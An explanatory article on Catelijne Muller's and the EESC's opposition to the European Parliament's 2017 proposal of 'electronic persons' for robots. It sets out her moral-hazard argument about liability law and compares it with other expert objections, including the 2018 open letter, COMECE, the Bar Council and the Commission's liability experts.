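# Catelijne Muller's opposition to legal personhood for robots and AI systems

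## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, to study how to compensate people harmed by robots. One option on its list was to make the most advanced robots "electronic persons", which would owe the compensation themselves. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, rejected that option on 31 May 2017 in an opinion drafted by Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer. She objected that it would weaken the incentives that liability law creates. Other experts opposed it in an open letter in 2018. The dispute depends partly on what the Parliament asked for, which was much less than the phrase "electronic persons" suggests.

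### The legal terms

Legal personality, or legal personhood, is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or go to court and the duty to pay damages. Companies have it as well as humans. For example, a bakery company can own its ovens, and can owe damages to a customer who breaks a tooth on a stone in its bread.

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm, and it is separate from criminal punishment. For example, a cyclist who carelessly scratches a parked car has to pay to repaint it. The victim usually has to show fault, meaning that the other person failed to take proper care.

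Under strict liability, a victim must prove the damage and its cause but not fault. Where the law makes dog owners strictly liable, the owner pays for a bite even after taking every reasonable precaution. Product liability is a producer's liability for damage caused by a defect in its product, as when a badly wired kettle burns someone. In 2017, a 1985 directive governed product liability in the EU. It required the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless.

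Moral hazard, an idea from economics, is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of the harm. A driver may park more roughly, for example, once an insurer pays for every scratch. In *Could Robots Be Persons?*, a Philosophy Talk broadcast, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson applied the idea to robots and warned that designers would escape liability for what their artefacts did.

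### The report and the votes

Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, was the Parliament's rapporteur on robotics, the member who drafts a committee's report and presents it for adoption. The Legal Affairs Committee had set up a working group on the subject in January 2015. Delvaux's first text, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016. The committee approved an amended version on 12 January 2017, the same day as its press release, the European Parliament's *Robots* (2017). The vote was 17 to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The full Parliament debated the report on 15 February and adopted it the next day as the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

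Sources give two different counts of that last vote. The official procedure file, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, has 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. The press release of 16 February, whose Bulgarian version is the European Parliament's *Роботика* (2017), has 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe's news report of the sitting, *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, also gives 396 to 123. The lower count is therefore better supported, although Agence Europe may have taken its numbers from the press release. On both counts, supporters outnumbered opponents by a little over three to one.

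The Parliament's vote asked the Commission to consider legal personhood for robots, among other things, but did not create any law. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. The Parliament noted in its press release that the Commission can decline if it gives its reasons. The Parliament wanted a directive on robotics and liability that would deal with questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years.

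### Why the ordinary rules might fail

An EU resolution opens with recitals, lettered paragraphs that give the reasons for what follows. Recitals Z to AI contain the case for new liability rules, and the idea of electronic persons makes little sense without it.

The European Parliament began its case by observing that some robots can now learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions", so that they behave more and more like agents. It defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence, and called this autonomy "of a purely technological nature". It made no claim about consciousness, feelings or free will. Parliament argued that the more autonomous a robot becomes, the harder it is to treat it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, operator, owner or user. It therefore asked whether the ordinary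 rules are enough, and whether robots fit an existing legal category or need a new one.

Under existing law, a robot cannot itself be liable. A victim can recover damages from a human or a company if the robot's act can be traced to that specific party, who could have foreseen and avoided it. Product liability also applies to robots, as do the rules on users whose behaviour leads to harm. The Parliament argued that when robots decide for themselves, the traditional rules would no longer identify who has to pay. In its view, the 1985 product liability directive would not solve this, because it covered only manufacturing defects and required the victim to prove the defect. A robot that learns from its own "variable experience" may cause harm that nobody foresaw, even if it has no manufacturing defect.

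Lawyers and philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no human or company is liable under the existing rules. For example, a care robot might spend a year in one flat learning faster ways to fetch things, then knock over a visitor, who breaks a hip. If the visitor sues, the manufacturer can show that the robot worked as designed on the day of sale, and the owner can show that they followed the manual and had no reason to expect the new shortcut. The programmer wrote a learning routine that has worked safely in thousands of other homes. The visitor then has nobody to claim compensation from.

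The recitals also state that rules written for human bargaining do not fit machines that choose their trading partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. This is probably why the option of electronic personality extends beyond accidents to robots that "otherwise interact with third parties independently".

The argument works well against fault rules, which depend on what someone could have foreseen, and against the old directive, which depended on a defect. It works much less well against strict liability in general. Parliament conceded in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Under paragraph 54 of the resolution, a victim would then need to prove only the damage and the causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. If the law made manufacturers strictly liable in this way, the visitor with the broken hip would win,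 however surprising the shortcut was. Recital AH does say that strict liability "may not be sufficient", but the reason given is that the directive requires proof of a defect, and a new law could drop that requirement. The recitals therefore give far more reason to change the liability rules than to add a new kind of person.

### The options in paragraph 59

In paragraph 59 of its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". Most of the examples that follow do not concern personhood.

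First, producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to insure against the damage their robots might cause, as car owners already do. The Parliament said that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas insurance for robots should take account of everyone in the chain who might bear some responsibility.

A compensation fund would pay where no insurance policy did. The clause on the fund states that it should "not only" serve this purpose, but names no other. Delvaux's 2016 draft included a second purpose, which was to allow "various financial operations in the interests of the robot", including investments, donations and payments to robots for their services. Under that draft, robots could have had something like an income. The 2017 text dropped this passage but kept the words "not only".

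Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could get limited liability, a cap on what they could lose, if they paid into the fund or jointly took out insurance. The Commission was also to decide whether there should be one general fund or one for each category of robot, and whether contributors should pay a single fee when the robot went on the market or pay throughout its life. A public register would use an individual number to link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and the limit of the fund's liability for property damage.

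Electronic personality is the last option in the resolution, and only for "in the long run", when at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could have the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The practical difference from the other options is that the electronic person itself would owe the compensation, whereas with insurance or a fund the law can leave that debt with a manufacturer or an owner and just ensure that there is money to pay it. An electronic person would therefore need its own assets, presumably from a fund of the kind just described, although the resolution never connects the two.

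### Limits that the phrase hides

Several other passages of the resolution conflict with the popular idea that robots would take the blame. In paragraph 56 the European Parliament stated that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with "a human and not a robot". In paragraph 3 it said that humans must have control over intelligent machines at all times. In paragraph 52 it ruled out restricting the type or extent of damages "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent", except in cases of property damage. The caps in paragraph 59 could therefore apply only to property damage. An injured person's claim would be unlimited, but it would be worth very little if the only debtor were an electronic person with an empty fund.

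The annex, which sets out what the Parliament wanted in the directive itself, does not mention electronic persons. Its passage on civil liability calls for compulsory insurance and a back-up fund.

The Parliament caused some of the confusion itself. In the Bulgarian version of its press release, members invite the Commission to create a special legal status for robots in the long term, but the resolution asks the Commission only to consider the implications of one. Delvaux's draft had gone further than the resolution. It plainly called the ordinary liability rules "insufficient" and said new ones had to focus on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts. Electronic persons were to have "specific rights and obligations", with no mention of the long term. Under the draft, other parties' responsibility also fell as the robot's autonomy rose. The resolution nearly reverses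 this by giving a robot's trainer more responsibility the greater the robot's autonomy and the longer its training.

The committee had already softened the recitals by the time it tabled its version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 27 January. But the draft had asked for strict liability "as a rule", which would have kept humans and companies paying for damage. The resolution let the Commission choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects.

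### How Delvaux defended the idea

Delvaux gave her fullest explanation in the European Parliament's *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), a press service interview first published on the day of the committee vote. She described a limited "electronic personality", at least for cases where someone needs compensation, and compared it to the legal status that companies already have. She said this would take time, but that Europe immediately needed a legal framework for robots already on sale or due within the next decade. For these robots she offered two more familiar options. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would pay because it is best placed to limit the damage, and could then turn to its suppliers. The alternative was to test and assess risks beforehand and have all parties contribute to compensation. She also insisted that a robot is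 not a human being and never will be, and that it may display empathy without feeling any.

The comparison with companies fairly answers anyone who thinks a legal person must have a mind or a body. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian social democrat, made the same comparison in the plenary debate of 15 February. The report's supporters also stressed the interests of victims. In the published explanations of vote (European Parliament, 2017), Andrejs Mamikins, another social democrat, said that the status would make compensation easier "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed". No one on this side of the argument said that robots deserve rights.

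The debate, recorded verbatim in the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), was rougher. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, dismissed electronic persons as "pure science fiction". Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech conservative, objected that European law had needed only natural and legal persons since the Romans. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, quoted the clause as if it were an outright demand for the new status. Others objected to the effect on liability. Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, said that the status would free manufacturers and users from all responsibility, to the delight of powerful lobbies, and Marijana Petir, a Croatian Christian democrat, made a similar complaint. Even Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green who welcomed the report, insisted that a natural or legal person must stand behind every decision a robot takes.

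Delvaux had opened by saying that there was no question of treating robots as humans. In her closing speech she returned to legal personality, which she called the question that makes people angry. She told the chamber that the report asked the Commission to examine the legal solutions under discussion and what they would mean for liability and compensation, but did not say that robots must have legal personality. She was astonished that a parliament should refuse to debate ideas that scholars had already published in books. She said she only wanted people to look calmly, argue, listen and then decide.

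This was an accurate account of the text but a weak reply to Lebreton and Petir, because it gave no reason to think that manufacturers would stay as careful once a robot could be liable for damages in their place. The Commission promised nothing. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, pointed to existing safety laws and an ongoing review of the product liability directive, and said that the Parliament's measures needed wider consultation first.

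The plenary kept electronic personality on the list the next day. But Delvaux was unhappy with the result because a coalition of liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives had, in her view, refused to face what robots might do to jobs, and had voted down her call for a debate on a basic income.

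## Muller's argument against electronic personality

The EESC answered the Parliament three and a half months after the vote on electronic persons. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the answer, belonged to the Workers' Group, one of the committee's three groups, and later chaired its permanent study group on AI. The committee had decided in September 2016, on its own initiative, to write an opinion on AI. Delvaux's draft already existed by then, but the Parliament had not yet adopted anything. Liability was only a small part of the opinion's subject.

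The final text, whose Polish version is the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), covers eleven areas in which AI causes problems for society, from privacy and education to war. It discusses legal personality in two sentences of its recommendations (paragraph 1.12) and a few more in the body (paragraph 3.33).

The committee adopted the opinion on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. Members voted on the whole document, so the margin is little evidence of their views on legal personality. On the day of the debate, Perlongo (2017) announced in *Livestream* that the committee would express "conflicting views" on the question. That could mean that members disagreed with one another, or only that the committee disagreed with the Parliament. The debate did not change the recommendation. The committee's internal market section had approved an earlier version, the EESC's *Kunstmatige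 intelligentie* (2017), on 4 May, and its paragraph 1.12 already contained the same points.

### Why liability makes manufacturers careful

In paragraph 3.33, the committee started with the same question as the Parliament, which was who is liable when an AI system causes harm, especially if the system keeps learning after it is put to use. It accurately described electronic personality as an option the Parliament wanted studied. It then rejected every form of legal personality for robots and AI because it believed the moral hazard would be unacceptable.

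The argument starts with liability law, which compensates victims and also prevents some harm, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. The committee's later English texts combine these two effects in the phrase "the preventive remedial effect of liability law". The preventive effect depends on the manufacturer expecting to pay. The EESC argued that this effect may disappear once the risk passes from the manufacturer to the robot.

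A robot is a particularly bad place to put that risk because losing money does not deter it. If a manufacturer shifts liability to the supplier of a faulty sensor, the supplier has a reason to make better sensors, but nobody gains such a reason if the liability shifts to the robot. The committee did not spell out this step, but it wrote elsewhere in the opinion that the AI systems of the day contained no ethical values and that people had to supply them.

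In paragraph 1.12, the committee warned of moral hazard in the use of AI as well as in its development. A warehouse company, for example, has less reason to slow down its lifting robots or fence them off from staff if the robots themselves owe the damages.

In paragraph 1.12 the committee wrote that legal personality would undermine the effect of liability law, but in 3.33 it wrote only that the effect may disappear once the producer no longer bears the risk. The more cautious version is better because it applies only if the law releases the producer from liability, and the Parliament had not said whether manufacturers would remain liable alongside an electronic person.

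### The argument in numbers

The committee put no numbers on this argument, so this example is invented. A manufacturer discovers a defect in its delivery robots. If it does nothing, the defect will injure ten people, and each injury will cost €500,000. Fixing the whole fleet would cost €2 million.

A manufacturer that is liable for the injuries will fix the defect, because the fix costs €2 million and the damages would be €5 million. If the robots are liable instead, and the manufacturer owes only a flat €1 million to the fund that pays their debts, it owes that amount whether or not anyone gets hurt, so the fix would only add to its expenses.

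| What the manufacturer pays | If it fixes the defect | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer is liable | €2 million | €5 million |
| The robots are liable | €3 million | €1 million |

If the manufacturer does nothing, the ten victims have valid claims for €5 million against a fund that holds €1 million. They go €4 million short, or €400,000 each if they share the money equally. The shortfall arises because the fund runs out, not because of a legal cap. The manufacturer has saved €2 million by allowing €5 million of harm, so both effects of liability law have failed.

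Muller's argument depends mostly on the payment being flat. The article *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* supports the assumption behind the flat payment, that legal personhood for robots would mainly serve to cap liability. But it adds that personhood would not necessarily change who bears the costs of a robot's functioning. For example, if the manufacturer had to refill the fund after every accident, it would eventually pay the full €5 million and would again choose the fix. The Parliament had left open whether contributors should pay once or throughout a robot's life, and a single payment fits Muller's argument best.

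The committee wanted safety rules as well as liability. It proposed that AI systems should have to meet specific safety requirements before anyone put them into use, and that policymakers, specialists, companies and civil society groups should set those requirements together. Such requirements might force the manufacturer in the example to fix its robots whoever was liable. They would help less with a robot that learned a dangerous habit a year after passing its tests, and the committee itself asked how learning after sale would affect safety. In those cases, the prospect of paying damages gives the manufacturer a reason to keep monitoring its robots.

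### Abuse and the comparison with companies

The committee next claimed that people would misuse the new legal status, but it gave no example. The closest it came to an explanation was a warning in paragraph 3.31 against shifting responsibility for AI systems to an entity that nobody could effectively hold liable. The warning came at the end of a passage on taxing AI and sharing out the income from it.

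For example, a delivery company could register each of its most dangerous robots as a separate electronic person, put very little in each fund and keep the profits. This goes beyond ordinary moral hazard, in which a manufacturer that no longer has to pay may stop looking for defects. The delivery company would choose the legal form in order to avoid paying.

The committee also answered the best argument for electronic personality, Delvaux's comparison with companies. It said the comparison with their limited liability is unjustified because, with companies, a natural person (a human being) is always ultimately responsible.

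The committee did not elaborate on that sentence. It presumably meant that a company has directors who take its decisions and owners who lose money when it does harm, while an electronic person might have neither. The claim is doubtful if it is about who pays a company's debts, since limited liability normally protects shareholders from paying them. It is more plausible if it is about who takes the decisions.

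### What the committee left open

The EESC left open whether existing law was good enough. In the last sentence of paragraph 3.33, it asked for a study of how far existing rules settle who is liable. The study was to cover national and EU legislation and court decisions on product liability, strict liability and "own fault", which probably means the victim's own contribution to the harm. If the rules proved inadequate, the study was also to identify desirable legal solutions.

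So the opinion does not yet offer a remedy to the visitor whom the care robot knocked over in the earlier example. Muller and the committee rejected one way of closing the responsibility gap without choosing another. This is reasonable for an advisory body, but it limits the argument. Where existing rules make neither the manufacturer nor the owner liable, they create no pressure that electronic personhood could remove. The argument is strongest where the law already makes the manufacturer pay, or easily could.

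The committee and the Parliament disagreed less about liability than about electronic persons. Both doubted that the ordinary rules would be adequate for machines that learn, and the Parliament's preferred remedies also included strict liability. In June 2016, the Parliament's scientific foresight unit, STOA, had listed 39 EU regulations, directives and other texts that might need changing because of robotics and AI, in areas such as transport, health and energy. The committee wanted the review of these texts to start at once and offered to take part.

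### Human-in-command

The opinion's best-known phrase is "human-in-command". Muller explained it in the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, calling for an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". She wanted people not only to be able to switch machines off but also to decide "if, when and how AI is used", including which tasks they hand over and whether they accept AI that may put their safety, privacy or autonomy at risk.

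The opinion's passage on superintelligence mentions experts who want a "kill switch" or reset button for a system that has escaped control. The committee itself recommended human-in-command there. It also applied that phrase to ordinary work, saying that employees should help develop the AI systems they work with and keep enough control over their own work.

The EESC put the political side of the idea more sharply in *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a later opinion also drafted by Muller. The committee was responding to the Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI, which it found slightly "fatalistic", as if AI were something that happens to people and that they can only regulate. It urged the Commission always to keep open the option of not accepting a given type or use of AI at all.

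The 2017 opinion lists human-in-command and the rejection of legal personality as separate recommendations, and the committee did not derive one from the other. But the two are connected. If a hospital's managers decide whether to use a care robot, and for which patients, they should also answer for the results. Electronic personality could let them keep making those decisions while shifting liability to the robot.

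Human-in-command alone does not rule out electronic personality, however. The Parliament called for human control of intelligent machines in the same resolution that listed electronic persons as an option. A robot could owe damages from a fund and still have an off switch, and its owner could decide never to turn it on. The case against electronic personality therefore rests mainly on incentives.

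### Statements from 2018 to 2020

Muller and the bodies she worked with returned to legal personality several times over the next three years, mostly in a sentence or two. She spoke to the press on 7 June 2018, ahead of an EESC summit on AI. *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (Solal, 2018) reports that she regarded criminal liability for machines as absurd, because "there will always be a natural person to pursue". "Absurd" is the reporter's word, and only the quotation is certainly hers.

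Muller's remark was about punishment, whereas electronic personality concerned compensation. Still, her reason was close to the one the committee had given about companies, that a human being can always be found behind the harm. She was also more confident than the committee had been in its 2017 opinion, which left open whether someone could always be held liable under existing law for damage done by a learning system. She did not explain in the interview why prosecutors would find it easier to identify someone responsible.

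She also told Solal that the Commission had taken up her suggestions "almost 100%" in its AI strategy of April 2018. The article does not mention whether legal personality was among them.

The committee repeated its view in a January 2019 position paper on AI in Europe. It wrote that legal personality for robots or AI would "hollow out" the effect of liability law, with a risk of moral hazard in development and use, and that it "creates opportunities for abuse" (EESC, 2019). The wording is nearly identical to paragraph 1.12, and the committee noted that all the views in the paper came from opinions it had already adopted.

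The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the Commission and included Muller, took the same position on 26 June 2019. The group made more than a hundred policy recommendations. ALLAI, an organisation that Muller co-founded, listed fifteen of the most striking in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, and the tenth was to "refrain from establishing legal personality for AI systems or robots".

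The group gave two reasons, which the law firm Lexing (2019) reported in French. It said that legal personality for AI poses a significant moral hazard and is fundamentally incompatible with the principle of human agency and responsibility. The second reason makes human control an objection to legal personality in its own right, a link the EESC had not made in 2017.

Lexing asked whether these fears owed more to fantasy than to objective analysis. The criticism fits the moral hazard argument poorly, because moral hazard requires only that a company spend less on safety when it does not have to pay for accidents. It has more force against the claim about human agency, because the Parliament's resolution showed that people can support human control and still be willing to consider electronic persons.

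It is unclear how much of the recommendation was Muller's work. She was one of many members, and others had asked for the same thing. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops of the EU, had argued against legal personality in April 2017 in reply to a public consultation on robotics, as it recalled in *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges?*.

Muller's authorship is clearer in the white paper opinion, although this was again a committee text. She wrote it with a twelve-member study group from all three of the committee's groups, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller presents EESC opinion on EU Whitepaper on AI*. The committee adopted it on 15 July 2020 by 207 votes to none, with 6 abstentions.

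In that opinion the EESC wrote that it "continues to firmly oppose the introduction of any form of legal personality for AI". It gave the same reasons as in 2017, but did not repeat the comparison with companies. It said more about liability law as the alternative to legal personality. In 2017 it had asked whether existing liability law was adequate. Now it welcomed the Commission's clear position that existing liability rules apply to AI, and the Commission's effort to build on them. The Commission wanted to address cases where it is hard to tell which business is responsible, and to adapt the rules to systems whose functions change over time.

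This nearly solves the problem faced by the visitor with the broken hip, which was that the robot had changed since it was sold. Two paragraphs later, the committee introduced its objection to legal personality with the words "in any case", so it would have opposed electronic persons even if fixing the liability rules went badly.

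## The wider expert opposition

The Parliament had received expert advice against electronic persons four months before it voted. Its Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned a study of Delvaux's draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, who finished it in October 2016. Like most later critics, she reached Muller's conclusion without using Muller's main argument, which was about incentives. These critics more often argued that electronic personality made no legal sense, or that it threatened human dignity and rights.

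### The study the Parliament commissioned

Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, called the idea of robot personality "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Her central question was who acts for a legal person. The law treats humans as persons because they are human, whereas a company is a fiction that can act only through human representatives. If a human also represented each electronic person, she argued, the law would have built a sophisticated mechanism for a pointless result. If nobody did, the robot itself would have to take part in legal life. She thought a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own could not do that, and certainly not within the 10 to 15 years the draft considered.

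The first half of this argument is too hasty. Companies also have humans behind them, and their legal personality still serves a purpose, because it keeps the company's debts separate from those of its owners. An electronic person could likewise keep a robot's liabilities separate from its manufacturer's, which is what worried Muller.

Nevejans also thought that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would pay victims far more effectively. She took seriously the draft's phrase "specific rights and obligations". She wrote that a farm robot might demand leave, or a care robot might demand a salary before looking after an elderly person, and then nobody would have a reason to buy one. She feared that the new status would blur the line between the living and the inert, and eventually demote humans to the rank of machines.

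She accepted that when a robot learns by itself, the cause of an accident may be hard to establish, and she found the draft's proposal of strict liability "very interesting". But she wanted a human to answer for the damage, through insurance.

The committee still kept electronic personality on its list. The phrase about rights and obligations was removed from the clause before the final vote, but there is no evidence that her study was the reason.

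### The open letter of 2018

Nevejans tried again in March 2018 with an open letter opposing legal personality for autonomous robots, which she feared the Commission would include in the AI strategy it was drafting. More than 100 people had already signed when Nevejans (2018), in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, asked colleagues to add their names. The letter is dated 5 April 2018, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reported that the letter's addressees included the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker.

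When the press took up the story in mid-April, Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries. The number had reached 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories included researchers, lawyers, ethicists, health specialists and business leaders. Among them were Noel Sharkey of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, and Sanja Dogramadzi, who works on medical robots in Bristol. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis signed as an organisation.

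The signatories wanted European rules for robots, but they objected to the premise that nobody could prove who was liable for damage done by a self-learning machine. In their view, that premise rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", a shallow understanding of how robots learn, and too much influence from science fiction.

They then went through three existing legal models and rejected each one. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* printed the argument in full:

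- **The natural person.** A robot with this status would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. That would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- **The company.** A company has humans who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- **The trust.** In a trust, one person (the trustee) manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories considered this too complex and specialised. They added that it would not settle who is liable, and that it would still need a human trustee in the last resort.

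The second and third points are hard to reconcile. The company model fails because no human stands behind the robot, while the trust model fails partly because a human would. This repeats Nevejans's dilemma of 2016. The whole argument also assumes that a new status must copy an existing one, but the Parliament had asked about a "specific" status for robots.

Muller's argument is hard to find in the letter, which bases its case on legal coherence and human rights. CBS News' *Experts Warn That Robots Should Not Be Given Legal Rights* reported that the experts had warned that manufacturers, programmers and owners could disclaim responsibility for their robots, but the letter's text in UP' Magazine contains no such warning. Some signatories certainly cared about the point, and Dogramadzi told TechSPARK that the creators of AI are "solely responsible for its actions".

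### Did the letter attack the right target?

Delvaux replied on 13 April, when the count stood at 162. Hansens reported her answer in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. Delvaux repeated that the Parliament had only asked for a study, and said it had never intended to give robots human rights. She accused the experts of having read only part of her report, and said this surprised her because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She preferred to make the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it. Her reply was less favourable to legal personhood than her January 2017 interview, in which she had described a limited electronic personality.

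On human rights, Delvaux was right about the resolution, which proposed a status for paying damages and did not mention dignity or citizenship for robots. The objection fits her 2016 draft, the text Nevejans had studied, much better, because that draft included "rights and obligations" and payments to robots. The sociologist James Hughes also criticized the passage on human rights, telling Gizmodo that its argument was circular because it amounted to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. Hughes agreed that the robots of the day had no moral standing, but did not want the law to rule out such standing for later ones.

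In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, regretted that most press reports of the committee vote had led on personhood, because the report had "much else to commend it". He praised its code of conduct for robot designers, its call for risk assessments in funding proposals, its demands for transparency and its plan for a European agency to recommend standards. He nonetheless opposed electronic persons, which he called "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist".

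### The bishops' objection

The fullest argument from human dignity came from COMECE, the Catholic bishops' organisation. Its secretariat objected to paragraph 59 in *Public Consultation on the rules on liability of the producer* (2017), its reply to the Commission's public consultation on the product liability directive in April 2017. The secretariat argued that the human person is the foundation of every legal order, and that responsibility requires a capacity for freedom, which is "more than autonomy". A robot that chooses its own route through a warehouse is autonomous in the Parliament's technical sense, but on this view it is not free and so cannot be responsible.

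The secretariat also cited Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law, and claimed that putting robots on the same level as humans would conflict with it. However, the article guarantees legal personality to humans without obviously reserving it for them. If it did reserve it for humans, companies could not have legal personality either.

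COMECE also gave a more practical warning, that legal personality does not stay confined to liability. Robots that had it might acquire rights and duties under contract law, copyright law and even family law. The warning has some merit, because a robot that owes damages needs at least the right to own the property it pays them with, though that right is far from a right to dignity.

COMECE quoted and endorsed Nevejans's conclusions, so its agreement with her is not independent support. It was also more confident than Muller's committee that existing law was good enough, citing the rules on defective products and on damage caused by things in a person's care. It opposed borrowing the liability rules for animals because that would move robots towards "the living".

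Muller shares little of this reasoning. In 2017 the EESC did not argue that electronic persons would acquire human rights or degrade humans. She came closest to these arguments in 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group appealed to human agency.

### Lawyers who saw no need for a new person

The Bar Council of England and Wales, which represents over 15,000 barristers, responded to a spring 2017 consultation by the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The Bar Council rejected legal personality for robots "at least during the transitional phase", meaning the next 10 to 15 years, because the law on cars and aircraft already contained the principles needed for robots.

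Under its plan, owners, operators or users would have to carry insurance, and an injured person could claim directly from the insurer. The victim would only have to show that the robot was involved in an accident, without proving fault or even that the robot caused the damage. A separate fund would pay if the robot was uninsured or nobody could trace it. The visitor with the broken hip would be paid quickly, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was to blame, such as a careless manufacturer.

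The barristers also asked how anyone would count electronic persons. If a company owns a hundred cars that run the same software and constantly exchange data with a central server, they might be one robot or a hundred. The answer would determine how many funds there were and which of them owed the money.

They accepted that general artificial intelligence might change the position. In 2017 they saw only systems built for particular tasks, and so saw no basis except convenience for treating any of them as a person. That argument and the open letter's complaint that robots were overrated are both weaker now that general-purpose models are in wide use, but the case for insurance does not depend on how clever the robot is.

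Researchers at Utrecht University raised further doubts at a seminar on 28 May 2018, according to RENFORCE Blog. Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create legal personhood for robots. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market, but it would be difficult to use that article to create an entirely new civil law regime for robots.

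The Parliament's definition of autonomy was also criticised because it excluded any external influence, yet somebody has to build every robot. It is also unclear what counts as a decision, since the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, could be said to take decisions. Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning argued that the human involvement in robots' actions could still be traced. The blog post's author left the seminar persuaded that the Parliament should have drafted paragraph 59 more cautiously, and signed the open letter.

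### The Commission's liability experts

The most careful legal case against personhood came in November 2019 from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a European Commission panel separate from the High-Level Expert Group on which Muller sat. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, concluded that legal personality was unnecessary for liability purposes. The experts argued that even when a fully autonomous system causes harm, the harm generally comes from a risk that the law can attribute to an existing person or company. Where it does not, they preferred new laws directed at individuals over creating a new category of legal person.

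They did not assume, as the open letter did, that legal personality brings human rights with it. They noted that it comes in many forms and could in theory consist of obligations alone. But a person with obligations and no assets could not compensate a victim. Someone would have to give the robot money, and the amount would in effect cap the liability.

They illustrated the problem with a driverless car that is itself liable for accidents. Somebody has to pay for its insurance or provide its assets. If the money runs out, victims will try to claim from the person who benefits from the car. The experts called this "piercing the electronic veil", after the way courts sometimes hold owners liable for their company's debts. If the money always covers what victims would receive under existing rules, making the car a legal person is "a mere formality".

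That last step holds for victims but not necessarily for manufacturers. If manufacturers pay a flat fee, as in the delivery robot example, making a safer car saves them no money, even when the fund pays every victim in full. Muller's objection therefore still applies in a case that the experts considered harmless, and the two arguments are strongest when combined.

Under the experts' own proposals, people who could reduce the risk would still bear the costs of harm. Whoever controls and benefits from a robot in a public place would be strictly liable if robots of that kind can typically cause significant harm. Producers would be liable for defects that appear after sale, as long as they still control the updates. The visitor hurt by the care robot would probably have to rely on the producer's liability, because the experts thought smart home appliances would not usually justify strict liability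 for the operator.

### Bryson and the problem of punishing a machine

Joanna Bryson's position is the closest to Muller's. In 2017 she wrote a paper on the Parliament's idea with two law professors, Tom Grant of Cambridge and Mihailis Diamantis of Iowa. They accepted that the law can make almost anything a legal person, but worried that humans would use robots to shield themselves from liability and that nobody could enforce a robot's own obligations once it ran out of money.

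Their warning example was the International Tin Council, an organisation set up by a group of states. It ran up large debts trading in tin and could not pay them when the price collapsed. The creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the states did not owe the money because the Council was a legal person and the debts were its own.

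Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, supplied a step that Muller's committee left out. She wrote that the law keeps order mainly by making the consequences of wrongdoing clear enough to dissuade people, and that no penalty a court can impose will matter to an AI system. A programmer can make a machine print a plea to stay out of jail, but cannot make it dread losing status and years of a short life as a human does.

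Bryson also had a better answer than the EESC to the comparison with companies. The committee had claimed that a human is always responsible in the end, but Bryson claimed only that corporate personality works to the extent that the humans who really control a company suffer when it does wrong. On that view, a company whose managers never suffer is a warning against electronic persons. She proposed requiring developers to document how they build and train a system and to log its decisions, so that a court can find the person who should answer for it.

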